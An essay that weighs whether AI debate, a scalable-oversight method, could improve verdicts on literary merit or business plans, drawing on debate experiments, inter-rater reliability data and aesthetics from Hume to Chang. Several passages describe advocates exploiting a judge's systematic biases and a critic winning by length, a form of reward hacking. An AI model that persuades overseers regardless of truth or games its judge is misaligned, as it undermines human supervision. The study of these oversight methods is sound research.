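# Debating literary merit, strategic soundness and other whole-work qualities that have no objective test

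## Whole-work qualities and how a debate before a judge works

A whole-work quality belongs to a work as a whole, and nobody can judge it from any one part. Literary merit and strategic soundness are examples. Questions about such qualities usually have no answer key, which would be an independent record of the correct verdicts for scoring a judge. People still argue about them, as prize juries do over novels and boards of directors do over plans. It is less clear whether arguing improves the verdict. Hearing two sides may show a judge something the judge had missed, or it may lead the judge to favor the better talker. Since 2018, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have studied a formal version of such arguments, called debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

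### What sets a whole-work quality apart

In a hypothetical 300-page novel, a schoolteacher dies in a fishing village, her brother tells the story, and the reader learns on page 280 who killed her. The investigation stalls for sixty pages in the middle while the brother describes the winter. Some critics call the novel the best book of its year, and others call it a good short story with padding.

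Another example is an invented Danish company that makes bicycle trailers and plans to enter the Canadian market. It would charge less than the established brands, accept losses for two years and rely on a single distributor. Half the board thinks the plan is sound, and half thinks it is reckless.

Who killed the teacher is a hidden fact, which a reader does not know on page 100 but learns on page 280. A misprint on page 112 is a local flaw, which a proofreader can confirm from that page alone. In the company's plan, the terms of the distributor's other contracts are a hidden fact, and an addition error in the table of shipping costs is a local flaw. Someone who says she does not enjoy sad books is stating a plain preference, and nobody can correct her about it.

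A critic who says the novel is good is making a claim that other critics can deny, with reasons, and no page contains the answer. The sixty winter pages might be tedious on their own and still necessary to the ending. They might also be beautifully written and too long for the book they are in. The same passage counts for or against the novel depending on everything around it. (The novel's length also belongs to the whole, but a word count settles that. Merit has no such procedure.)

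AI researchers draw a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) follows Jan Leike in treating the two as ends of a spectrum. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot specify how. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's errors lean in the same direction and asking more people does not cancel them. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through a medium called the aether.

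Whether literary merit is easy or difficult to supervise is open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy because people can give a reliable training signal for it. That seems right for an email or a paragraph, but less obviously right for a 300-page novel that divides critics. The Canadian plan looks more like a task they class as difficult, deciding which lines of research deserve resources. The distinction matters for debate because a judge who already judges well has little need of advocates. A judge with systematic faults has more to gain from them, but the more skilful advocates may learn to exploit those faults.

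### The procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out debate as a game for two AI agents and a human judge:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

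The judge needs an instruction, such as to reward whichever agent said "the most useful true thing". The game is for training, and an agent that has learned to win by being honest can afterwards answer the question without a debate.

Their running example is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent expects no further statement to change the judge's mind. It never covers beaches, prices or the weather in February, because the agents follow a single line of argument. An agent that abandons its line ("no, Hawaii!") loses. Irving and colleagues argue that if both agents are strong players, the line they choose is evidence about all the lines they left out, much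 as one game of Go between professionals shows an amateur which of the two is probably the better player.

A result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, supports the intuition. It models the judge as a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a single agent makes one statement x about a question q, the judge can confirm an answer if some x exists for which H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent then replies with y, the first agent wins only if some x exists such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further exchange adds another layer of "some" and "every". Irving and colleagues show that with enough layers and perfect play, debate answers any question in the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Without the opponent, the same judge can answer only questions in the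 class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

For example, suppose an agent gives a false count of the primes below a very large number. It must also give a count for each half of the range. The opponent names the half with the wrong count, the agent divides that half again, and so on until one number remains. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

A novel is too long to put into short statements, so the proposal lets agents reveal small parts of a large object as they argue. One of its sample questions is which article about cats is the best on the internet. The revealed parts must be genuine, because no one can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. In a debate over the fishing-village novel, one advocate argues that it is good and the other that it is not. The opponent quotes a dull page from the winter chapters. The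 defender quotes a line near the end that is powerful only because the reader sat through that winter. The opponent answers that ten pages of winter would have had the same effect, and the judge decides.

Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, but many later experiments assign opposing sides. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one verdict and the judge may ask questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person is also in a consultancy when they question one chatbot about its answer and then decide whether to accept it.

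### Four premises

The case for using debate on whole-work qualities needs four things to be true:

1. There is a better and a worse verdict on the work.
2. The advocates can point to grounds that the judge can check.
3. The side with the better verdict has the advantage when both sides argue well.
4. The judge combines the points into a sounder verdict than the one the judge held before.

If no verdict on the novel is better than any other, a debate can change the judge's verdict but cannot improve it. Expert critics do disagree, but their disagreement alone does not show that all verdicts are equally good. A debater can also admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent who does so and successfully defends the admission, for instance by arguing that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. An advocate could likewise argue that the novel and its nearest rival for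 a prize are not comparable.

Grounds that a judge can check will usually be pointers, which are references to a particular passage or detail offered as reasons for a verdict on the whole. Part of the checking is easy to automate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a tool compared each quotation with the source text and marked the ones that matched, and judges were told to trust only those. Such a tool can confirm that a passage quoted as dull is in the book, but not that it makes the book worse.

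The better side's advantage corresponds to the claim on which Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal, that a debater will find it easier to expose a falsehood than to keep one up. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the image and named different digits, one of them correct, then took turns uncovering pixels for a judge program that could see nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the agents chose the six, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The agents could select pixels but not falsify them, much as an advocate chooses passages to quote. But every image had a correct label. In the dispute over the novel, both advocates may quote accurately and believe what they argue, so there may be no lie to refute, and it is harder to say what would give the better side an advantage. Persuasive skill, meaning an advocate's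 ability to win the judge over regardless of which side it argues, may decide the debate instead.

Proponents of debate have worried from the start about how a judge gets from separate points to a verdict. The prime-counting debate works because the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole, but nobody can add the merit of pages 1 to 150 to the merit of pages 151 to 300. Irving and colleagues concede that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not otherwise, particularly if people cannot formalise their criteria. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. For example, ten dull passages from the same sixty pages are not ten independent reasons against the novel, and three sales forecasts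 based on one market survey are not three independent reasons for the Canadian plan.

### What happens when there is an answer key

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a competing false one, in three turns of at most 100 words. Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 41.3% picked the true statement beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. In the consultancy condition, where 80 people heard from a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

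These effects are not large. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. The final nine-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance in samples of this size. The count of changed minds, nineteen against four, is better evidence that debate helped.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

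The 2024 studies fit that reading. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges could not see the story they were answering questions about, and human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task but had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no private text to draw on. Literary merit is therefore among the less promising cases for debate, because a judge can read the novel. A director voting on the Canadian plan may know little about Canadian retail, so the advocates have more information to supply.

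The participants' ability also matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, while a second was free to agree or disagree. Debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues call the extension to fuzzier domains a hypothesis that still needs work.

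Debate can also lose to simpler arrangements. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small AI judges expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges scored 19.6% alone and 49.2% with debate, about what they would have scored by picking one of the two answers at random. They scored 57.0% when they were given a separate one-sided case for each answer, with no exchange between the advocates, and 62.1% when the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change sides.

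The rules of a debate can also favour one side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics by having it both propose solutions and criticise them before a weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms. With a limit of up to 150 words, the training worked, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic. The limit also kept the critic from explaining its criticisms fully, which would probably matter more in a debate about a novel than in one about a mathematics problem.

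All these experiments assume the first of the four premises, since someone wrote down the right answers in advance. Carro and colleagues explain that they used questions with known answers because debates on subjective questions could show whether judges change their minds, but a change of mind would not necessarily mean better judgment.

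## How far expert critics disagree, and whether a correct verdict exists

The opinion of other qualified readers is the closest thing to an answer key for the fishing-village novel. If nearly all of them admired it, a judge who thought it worthless after a debate would probably be wrong. But if qualified readers agree only about as often as people who guess, it is harder to defend the first premise of the case for debate, that some verdicts are better than others.

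### Agreement about stories

For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), researchers asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they judge fiction, and condensed their 126 answers into fourteen yes-or-no questions. Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, then judged 48 short stories without knowing who had written them, with three experts assigned to each story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three AI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3) each wrote twelve more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots.

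Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two critics who toss coins will agree about half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two critics agree on 70% of stories and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20 divided by 0.50, or 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With more than two judges, Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over every pair. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across the fourteen questions, with an average of 0.41.

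In this study, experts agreed less about whether a plot holds together than about voice or theme. The kappas in the table come from the study, and the other two columns are calculated from its published pass rates.

| Question about the story | Kappa | Pairs of experts giving the same answer | Kappa from the story's source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its parts form a unified whole? (coherence) | 0.27 | 64% | 0.28 |
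| Are its turns surprising and appropriate? (plot) | 0.39 | 71% | 0.40 |
| Are its perspectives diverse and convincing? (voice) | 0.44 | 77% | 0.31 |
| Would a reader get an original idea from it? (theme) | 0.66 | 87% | 0.43 |

The last column shows the kappas that experts would reach if they could tell only which source a story came from and otherwise answered at random, saying yes as often as the real experts did for that source. Those rates differed widely. On the coherence question, 91.7% of the verdicts on *New Yorker* stories were yes, against 22.2% for GPT-3.5. On plot and coherence, the real experts agreed no more than these hypothetical ones would. They agreed that the magazine's stories were better made than the machines', but among stories from the same source they agreed about as often as chance predicts. On voice and theme, they also agreed somewhat about particular stories.

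These figures are rough, because there were only twelve stories per source. Still, no question on the list produced less agreement than the one about coherence, the quality that most plainly belongs to a whole work.

Experts agreed more on the total number of tests each story passed, where their counts had a correlation of 0.69, and the *New Yorker* story came first in 89% of the rankings. But the same wide gap between the sources inflates both figures. A prize jury compares books that were all good enough to be shortlisted, so it has no such gap to work with. The gap between human and AI writing has also changed since. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the human text 82.7% of the time when the model worked only from its prompt. After researchers trained the model further on high-quality books, experts preferred the AI text 62.2% of the time.

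Other studies report more agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which Baer, Kaufman and Gentile found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Teenagers' writing probably varies more in quality than published fiction does, which would make agreement easier. The usual method in this field defines a product as creative to the extent that experts independently agree that it is. This is convenient for research, but it assumes that expert agreement indicates creativity instead of testing whether it does.

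### Unsigned poems and a retyped novel

The most famous demonstration of disagreement about literature is older and reports no kappa. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave poems without their authors' names to readers at Cambridge, mostly students of English, and asked for written comments. His book *Practical Criticism* (1929) discusses the responses to thirteen poems. Many readers dismissed poems by John Donne, Gerard Manley Hopkins and D. H. Lawrence, while poems by writers few people now read won warm praise.

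Richards was more interested in why the students disagreed than in how much. Many had failed to work out a poem's literal meaning. Others had reacted to a private memory stirred up by a line, or had supplied a ready-made feeling about death or childhood. Part of the disagreement therefore rested on errors that an opponent could expose, such as misread sentences, and to that extent the experiment is encouraging for debate. It is weaker evidence about expert critics, because the readers were undergraduates.

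Professionals can be embarrassed in the same way. In 1975 a man named Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin rejected it, although the publisher's letter expressed "admiration for writing and style", according to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. One rejection proves little, and a publisher may admire a book and still doubt that it will sell.

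### Three kinds of noise

Critics do not always agree with themselves either. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including some poured three times from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three pours within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

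Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" and divide it into three kinds. Level noise arises because some judges are consistently harsher or kinder than others, like a reviewer who gives nearly every novel two stars. Pattern noise arises because judges react differently to particular cases. A critic who is generous to most books but cannot bear slow ones will mark down the sixty winter pages every time. Occasion noise, which Hodgson measured, occurs when the same judge gives the same work different scores for reasons unrelated to the work.

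In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used these categories to study 134,991 reviews of research proposals at four Norwegian funders. A grant proposal is more like the Canadian plan than like a novel, but reviewers also judge it as a whole, and they can't look up the right score. Where judges give scores, researchers usually report reliability as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works judged. At an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a quarter of the variation comes from the reviewers and the circumstances.

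A single review fell far short of that, with ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical proposal received raised the ICCs to between 0.50 and 0.65. Studies outside Norway have found similar figures for single reviews. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, report single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from several studies, but 0.80 from another.

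Hesselberg and colleagues then asked where the disagreement came from. They measured how far each reviewer's score, on a scale from 1 to 7, lay from the average for that proposal. The mean distance was 0.57 points. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in this distance. The proposals accounted for 24.1%, since some of them divided whoever read them. Another 55.2% was left over, belonging to particular pairings of reviewer and proposal or to the occasion, and the data do not separate those two. (Most of the rest was a difference between funders, which nearly vanished when the researchers left out one funder with twelve reviewers.)

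These are percentages of the variation in disagreement, so the 3.1% for reviewers' habits is not a share of the scores themselves. A more direct check gives a similar result. Correcting every score for its reviewer's general severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore pattern and occasion noise, and replacing the harsh reviewers would barely reduce it.

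Specialists in a proposal's subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average distance, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may get the most complicated proposals. Disagreement was highest in the humanities, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from one funder.

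The Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreement in points of any funder, but also the lowest ICC. Its proposals received similar scores, so even small differences between reviewers were large compared with the differences between proposals. A literary shortlist creates the same problem. Jurors who would all rank a *New Yorker* story above a GPT-3.5 story may hardly agree at all when choosing between six accomplished novels.

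### What averaging can repair

Adding judges makes the average score more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If one judge has reliability r, a share r of the variation in scores comes from the works and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging k independent judges leaves the first part alone and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to:

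kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.29, the highest figure among the Norwegian funders, the average of three judges' scores has a reliability of 0.87/1.58, or about 0.55. With seven judges it is 0.74, and it takes eight to pass 0.75. With r = 0.18, it takes fourteen.

In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators rated short Persian literary texts, and their average ratings had an ICC of 0.49 for overall creativity and 0.40 for originality. Applying the formula in reverse gives a single annotator's reliability as about 0.16 for creativity and 0.12 for originality. The single-annotator figures are the relevant ones for debate, because a debate usually ends with one judge's verdict. Even if the debate improves that judge's understanding, a second judge who hears it may well decide differently.

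The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. But each critic's score might combine the novel's merit, a bias that all the critics share, and an error of the critic's own. Averaging a hundred critics' scores nearly cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If every juror overrates long novels, a bigger jury will overrate them more consistently. This shared taste will even raise the ICC, because the formula counts it as a real difference between the books. Judges can therefore agree closely and still be wrong, as the nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the aether did.

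Guthrie and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence on the effectiveness of grant review points to a bias of this kind, against innovative research. They also found that reviewers' scores predict later performance weakly at best, and in several studies not at all, though those studies mostly measured performance by publications and citations, which are imperfect measures. Two researchers they cite think reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30% of applications but can't predict which are in the top 10%.

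A debate may have an advantage over a larger panel because an advocate can point out that the judge is marking a book down for being strange. Averaging the panel's scores would not reveal that bias. Whether advocates correct shared biases or exploit them is a separate question.

### Hume's true judges

None of these figures shows whether a correct verdict exists. Critics' scores would scatter if each novel had a certain merit that critics perceived badly, but also if there were no merit to perceive and critics had different tastes. Philosophers have tried to say what would make one verdict better than another, and the answer affects what a debate could find.

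The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), wanted to keep two thoughts that seem to conflict. Beauty is a matter of feeling, and yet anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is talking nonsense. His argument has five steps:

1. Beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the book.
2. Certain properties of books are nevertheless fitted by human nature to produce that feeling. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day.
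3. A reader can fail to respond to these properties because of some defect, much as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours.
4. A few critics are free of such defects. They have good sense, a delicate taste that picks out small ingredients in a mixture, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice.
5. The "joint verdict" of these true judges is the standard of taste.

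The argument depends mostly on its second step. The long survival of Homer shows that some works please people in very different societies, but few books have been tested this way, and that is far from enough to rank this year's novels. Hume accepts that his judges may disagree without either being at fault, because of their temperaments or the customs of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks it pointless to ask which preference is right.

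The best-known objection is that the argument is circular. Good books are the ones that true judges approve, but a true judge seems to be recognised by his approval of good books. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, sets out several replies. Peter Kivy points out that people can show good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, so these traits can be identified without first knowing which books are good. He also tries to infer delicacy of taste from a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor objects that someone may be deeply sensitive to events in life and still miss what is in a poem. Jeffrey Wieand replies that the circle affects only people's ability to find true judges, who might still exist. The standard would then be useless in practice, and Windsor adds that there would be no reason to believe it exists. James Noxon accepts the circle as a fair description of history,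 in which connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their reputation by appreciating them. However, this history does not show that critics deserve the authority they gained.

Windsor's own reply starts from works that have pleased many generations, from which critics can draw rough rules about what pleases. They can then use the rules to identify people with delicate taste, who notice merits or faults that others miss and can defend what they notice by citing a rule everyone accepts. Such a rule vindicates a critic as the discovery of a key in a cask vindicated two wine tasters in a story Hume borrows from *Don Quixote*. Critics identified this way can judge new works that time has not tested. This avoids the circle, because popularity over centuries does not depend on the true judges' approval.

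This reasoning is valid, but Windsor admits that the test of time is less reliable than it needs to be. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained his reputation only in the early twentieth. A critic who chose judges by the established masterpieces of 1800 would have accepted people who did not value Caravaggio.

Scholars also disagree about what a joint verdict is. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that it sets the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, not because the judges converge. This interpretation fits the evidence on experts better, but for many pairs of novels it would give a range of acceptable verdicts instead of one.

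If Hume is right, a debate can look for a correct verdict, the one the judge would reach without the defects Hume describes. Advocates can help correct several of these defects by sending the judge back to a chapter he read too quickly, or by comparing the novel with better and worse ones. Hume says that many people with a weak sense of beauty are capable of "relishing any fine stroke, which is pointed out to them". He also treats who counts as a good judge as a question of fact that can be argued. An advocate could therefore argue about the critics as well as the book, for instance by showing that the novel's admirers are all friends of its author. But where critics still disagree because of temperament, Hume's account gives the debate no correct verdict to find.

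### Disagreement without a mistake

Some philosophers would extend Hume's idea of blameless differences to taste in general. In a 2004 paper, Max Kölbel defined a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. Critics who disagree about the fishing-village novel might be an example.

There is a short argument that this cannot happen:

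1. Either the novel is good or it is not.
2. If it is good, the critic who denies it believes something false.
3. If it is not good, the critic who affirms it believes something false.
4. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of the critics has made one.

Kölbel avoids the problem by making truth about such matters relative to a perspective. A critic is mistaken only when they believe something false from their own perspective, so it may be that neither of these two is mistaken. John MacFarlane developed a different version, most fully in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), in which the truth of a claim about taste depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The admirer is correct by her standards to call the other critic's view false, and he is correct by his to call hers false. This helps to explain why people take back old verdicts. Someone who adored a novel at twenty and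 finds it mawkish at forty tends to say that she was wrong about it, not that it used to be good.

Opponents of relativism argue that if a verdict is true or false only relative to the perspective of the critic who gives it, two critics with opposing verdicts seem to be describing themselves, and it is unclear what they disagree about. MacFarlane's version of relativism preserves the disagreement, but each critic must then regard the other's view as false and cannot easily add that the other has made no mistake. Only someone who takes no side can see the disagreement as faultless.

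Another complaint is that much of this literature models aesthetic disagreement on remarks such as "this chili is tasty". Campuzano Gómez (2024), in *The Role of Arguing in Aesthetic Appreciation*, notes that both Kivy and Dominic McIver Lopes have made this criticism. People often produce evidence when they argue about novels and films, but rarely when they argue about chili. Kivy imagines a dentist and an accountant arguing over the comedy *The Philadelphia Story*. The dentist cites its humour and characters, while the accountant objects that it flatters people who inherited their money. Kivy thinks such arguments make sense only if each man is trying to convince the other of a truth. He concedes that this shows only what the two men believe, since people could argue as if there were a fact and be mistaken.

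Campuzano Gómez accepts Kivy's appeal to objectivity but thinks Kivy treats disputes about taste too much like disputes about facts. If several people contradict someone about the date of a battle, that may be reason enough for her to adopt their date. If they contradict her about a film, she has reason to be less confident and watch it again, but not simply to adopt their opinion. Someone defending a film also wants the other person to enjoy it, and a person can come to believe a film is good without enjoying it. This is a problem for debate, which records only which side the judge chooses. A judge who votes for a novel after hearing a clever defence may be taking the advocate's word for its merit without having felt it herself.

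If faultless disagreement is possible, the first premise needs rewording. One verdict may still be better than another for a given judge, and a debate could help that judge find the better one by correcting a misreading or showing that the judge's own standards favour the book. But the debate could not establish a verdict that binds a judge with different standards. A majority among ten judges would then indicate which standards are common, but would not be evidence of a truth about the novel.

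Judges could still assess the quality of the arguments. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes that literary scholars rate how well the evidence supports a reading, even when they weigh that evidence differently. An unusual reading may be better supported than a common one. A debate judged this way could usefully establish that the case for the novel is well made, but not that the novel is good. The board of the Danish company would likewise want to know whether the plan is sound, not just whether the case for it is well made.

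### Works on a par

Ruth Chang questions the assumption, mostly unchallenged by the other views, that two works must be equally good if neither is better. Suppose a prize jury compares the fishing-village novel with a comic novel about a family of dentists and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better novel, so the fishing-village novel could win by losing one dull page about winter. Most jurors would not think the cut settled anything, although it plainly improved the book. The novels were therefore not equal before the cut.

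When neither of two works is better and they are not equal, one conclusion is that they are incomparable, as Joseph Raz held about values in general. Chang disagrees. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from Talentlessi, a hopeless painter clearly worse than Mozart, up to Michelangelo. She argues that such a small difference should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart because Talentlessi is. If neither artist is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being on a par.

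The argument has the same structure as the puzzle about heaps, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Anyone who distrusts that reasoning may also distrust this argument about painters. John Broome instead argues that "better than" is vague, so in close cases it is indeterminate whether one work is better than the other.

On all of these views, some comparisons are still easy. Talentlessi is worse than Mozart, Ogilby is worse than Milton, and the experts in *Art or Artifice?* had little difficulty judging GPT-3.5's stories. The first premise is well supported in such cases, but hardly anyone needs a debate to settle them. It is weakest for close rivals, where people most want help and experts agree least.

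If two novels are on a par, a debate can still establish that they are. The advocates could show the judge that each book excels in its own way and that no modest improvement to either would decide between them. But if the rules require one side to win, the judge can't return that verdict and will have to pick a winner on something other than merit, such as the order of the speeches or the skill of the advocates. Irving and colleagues allow for a debater who argues that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. This would make the right answer possible, provided that judges reward it. In experiments that assign the debaters two opposing verdicts, nobody can argue that the novels are on a par.

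## What pointing to a passage can prove about a work

The second premise of the case for debate is that advocates can point to grounds the judge can check. Without such grounds, a debate can't lead the judge to the better verdict on a novel, even if there is one. On page 143 of the fishing-village novel, in the middle of the winter chapters, the brother gets up before dawn and salts the icy path from his house to the school. He describes the sack, the shovel and his cold hands in fourteen short sentences, then goes back to bed. One advocate quotes the page to show that the novel is lifeless, while the other quotes it to show that the novel is restrained and sad, because the school has stood empty since the schoolteacher died and nobody uses the path.

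Both advocates quote accurately, so a judge who checks the quotation learns nothing about which of them is right.

### The key in the cask

Hume tells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

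The key proves that each man had tasted something that really was in the wine and that other drinkers had missed. It does not prove their other claim, that the wine was good. The empty school is the same kind of evidence. A judge who overlooked it can turn back to the chapter where the village closes the school, and will then know that the defender read page 143 more carefully than the opponent did, but not whether the page is any good.

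Hume knew that most disputes about books have no key. If nobody had emptied the cask, he says, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, but harder to prove to bystanders. His substitute for the key is a general rule of art, which one can use against a bad critic in three steps:

1. State a principle that the critic accepts.
2. Illustrate it with examples that he admits have worked on him.
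3. Show that the same principle applies to the present work, where he felt nothing.

The novel's defender might say that a narrator's silence about grief can be more moving than tears. The critic agrees, because he was moved by the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who goes on serving guests while his father dies upstairs. The brother on page 143 is silent in the same way, so the critic must conclude that he ought to have been moved there too and that the fault is his own.

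Kant thought nobody has to accept the last step. *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments* (Avci, 2022) quotes a passage in which he imagines someone reading him a poem he dislikes and then citing famous critics to prove it beautiful. "I will stop my ears", he says. He would sooner believe that the critics' rules are false or do not apply to this poem. Hume concedes part of this. He thinks readers enjoy the Italian poet Ariosto in spite of his incoherent stories, but adds that if they enjoyed the incoherence itself, it could not be a fault, and the rule against it would be wrong. Since the rules come from what has pleased readers, a judge who still finds page 143 dull can reply that silence works for the butler but not for the brother.

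### A verdict, a reason and a norm

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg attacked a more formal version of Hume's procedure in a 1949 article, "Critical Communication". Cross (2017), in *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning*, quotes the three-part model that Isenberg rejected. Applied to page 143, it goes like this:

- **Verdict:** this novel is good.
- **Reason:** its narrator never names his grief.
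- **Norm:** any novel whose narrator never names his grief is, to that extent, good.

The verdict follows from the reason only if we also accept the norm, and nobody does, since reticence of this sort would ruin many comic novels. In a similar example from Cross, the critic Clement Greenberg admired flatness in Mondrian's paintings, but flatness would be a liability in a sculpture by Donald Judd. If every such norm fails, critics' reasons seem arbitrary.

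Isenberg avoided that conclusion by treating a critic's reasons as "directions for perceiving" rather than as proof. His example is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider, who drew attention to a "wavelike contour" in El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. Plenty of bad drawings have wavelike contours, so the phrase can hardly prove that this painting is good. But from it the viewer knows to look for a line that is not straight, instead of a colour or a mass, and then finds on the canvas a particular quality that the phrase could not have conveyed alone. Such remarks succeed when critic and viewer see the same thing.

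On this account, the defender of page 143 is giving the judge directions for rereading it. "Notice where the path goes" succeeds if the judge rereads the page and finds it sad. If he still finds it flat, the defender can offer more directions but no further proof.

Many philosophers have thought Isenberg conceded too much. As Gilmore (2013) puts it in *Criticism*, if a critic only causes other people to see a work as she does, it is unclear why anyone ought to agree with her. Cross observes that a blow to the head or a special pair of glasses might also change how someone sees a painting. This matters in a debate because both advocates are trying to change what the judge sees, and one of them may be misleading him.

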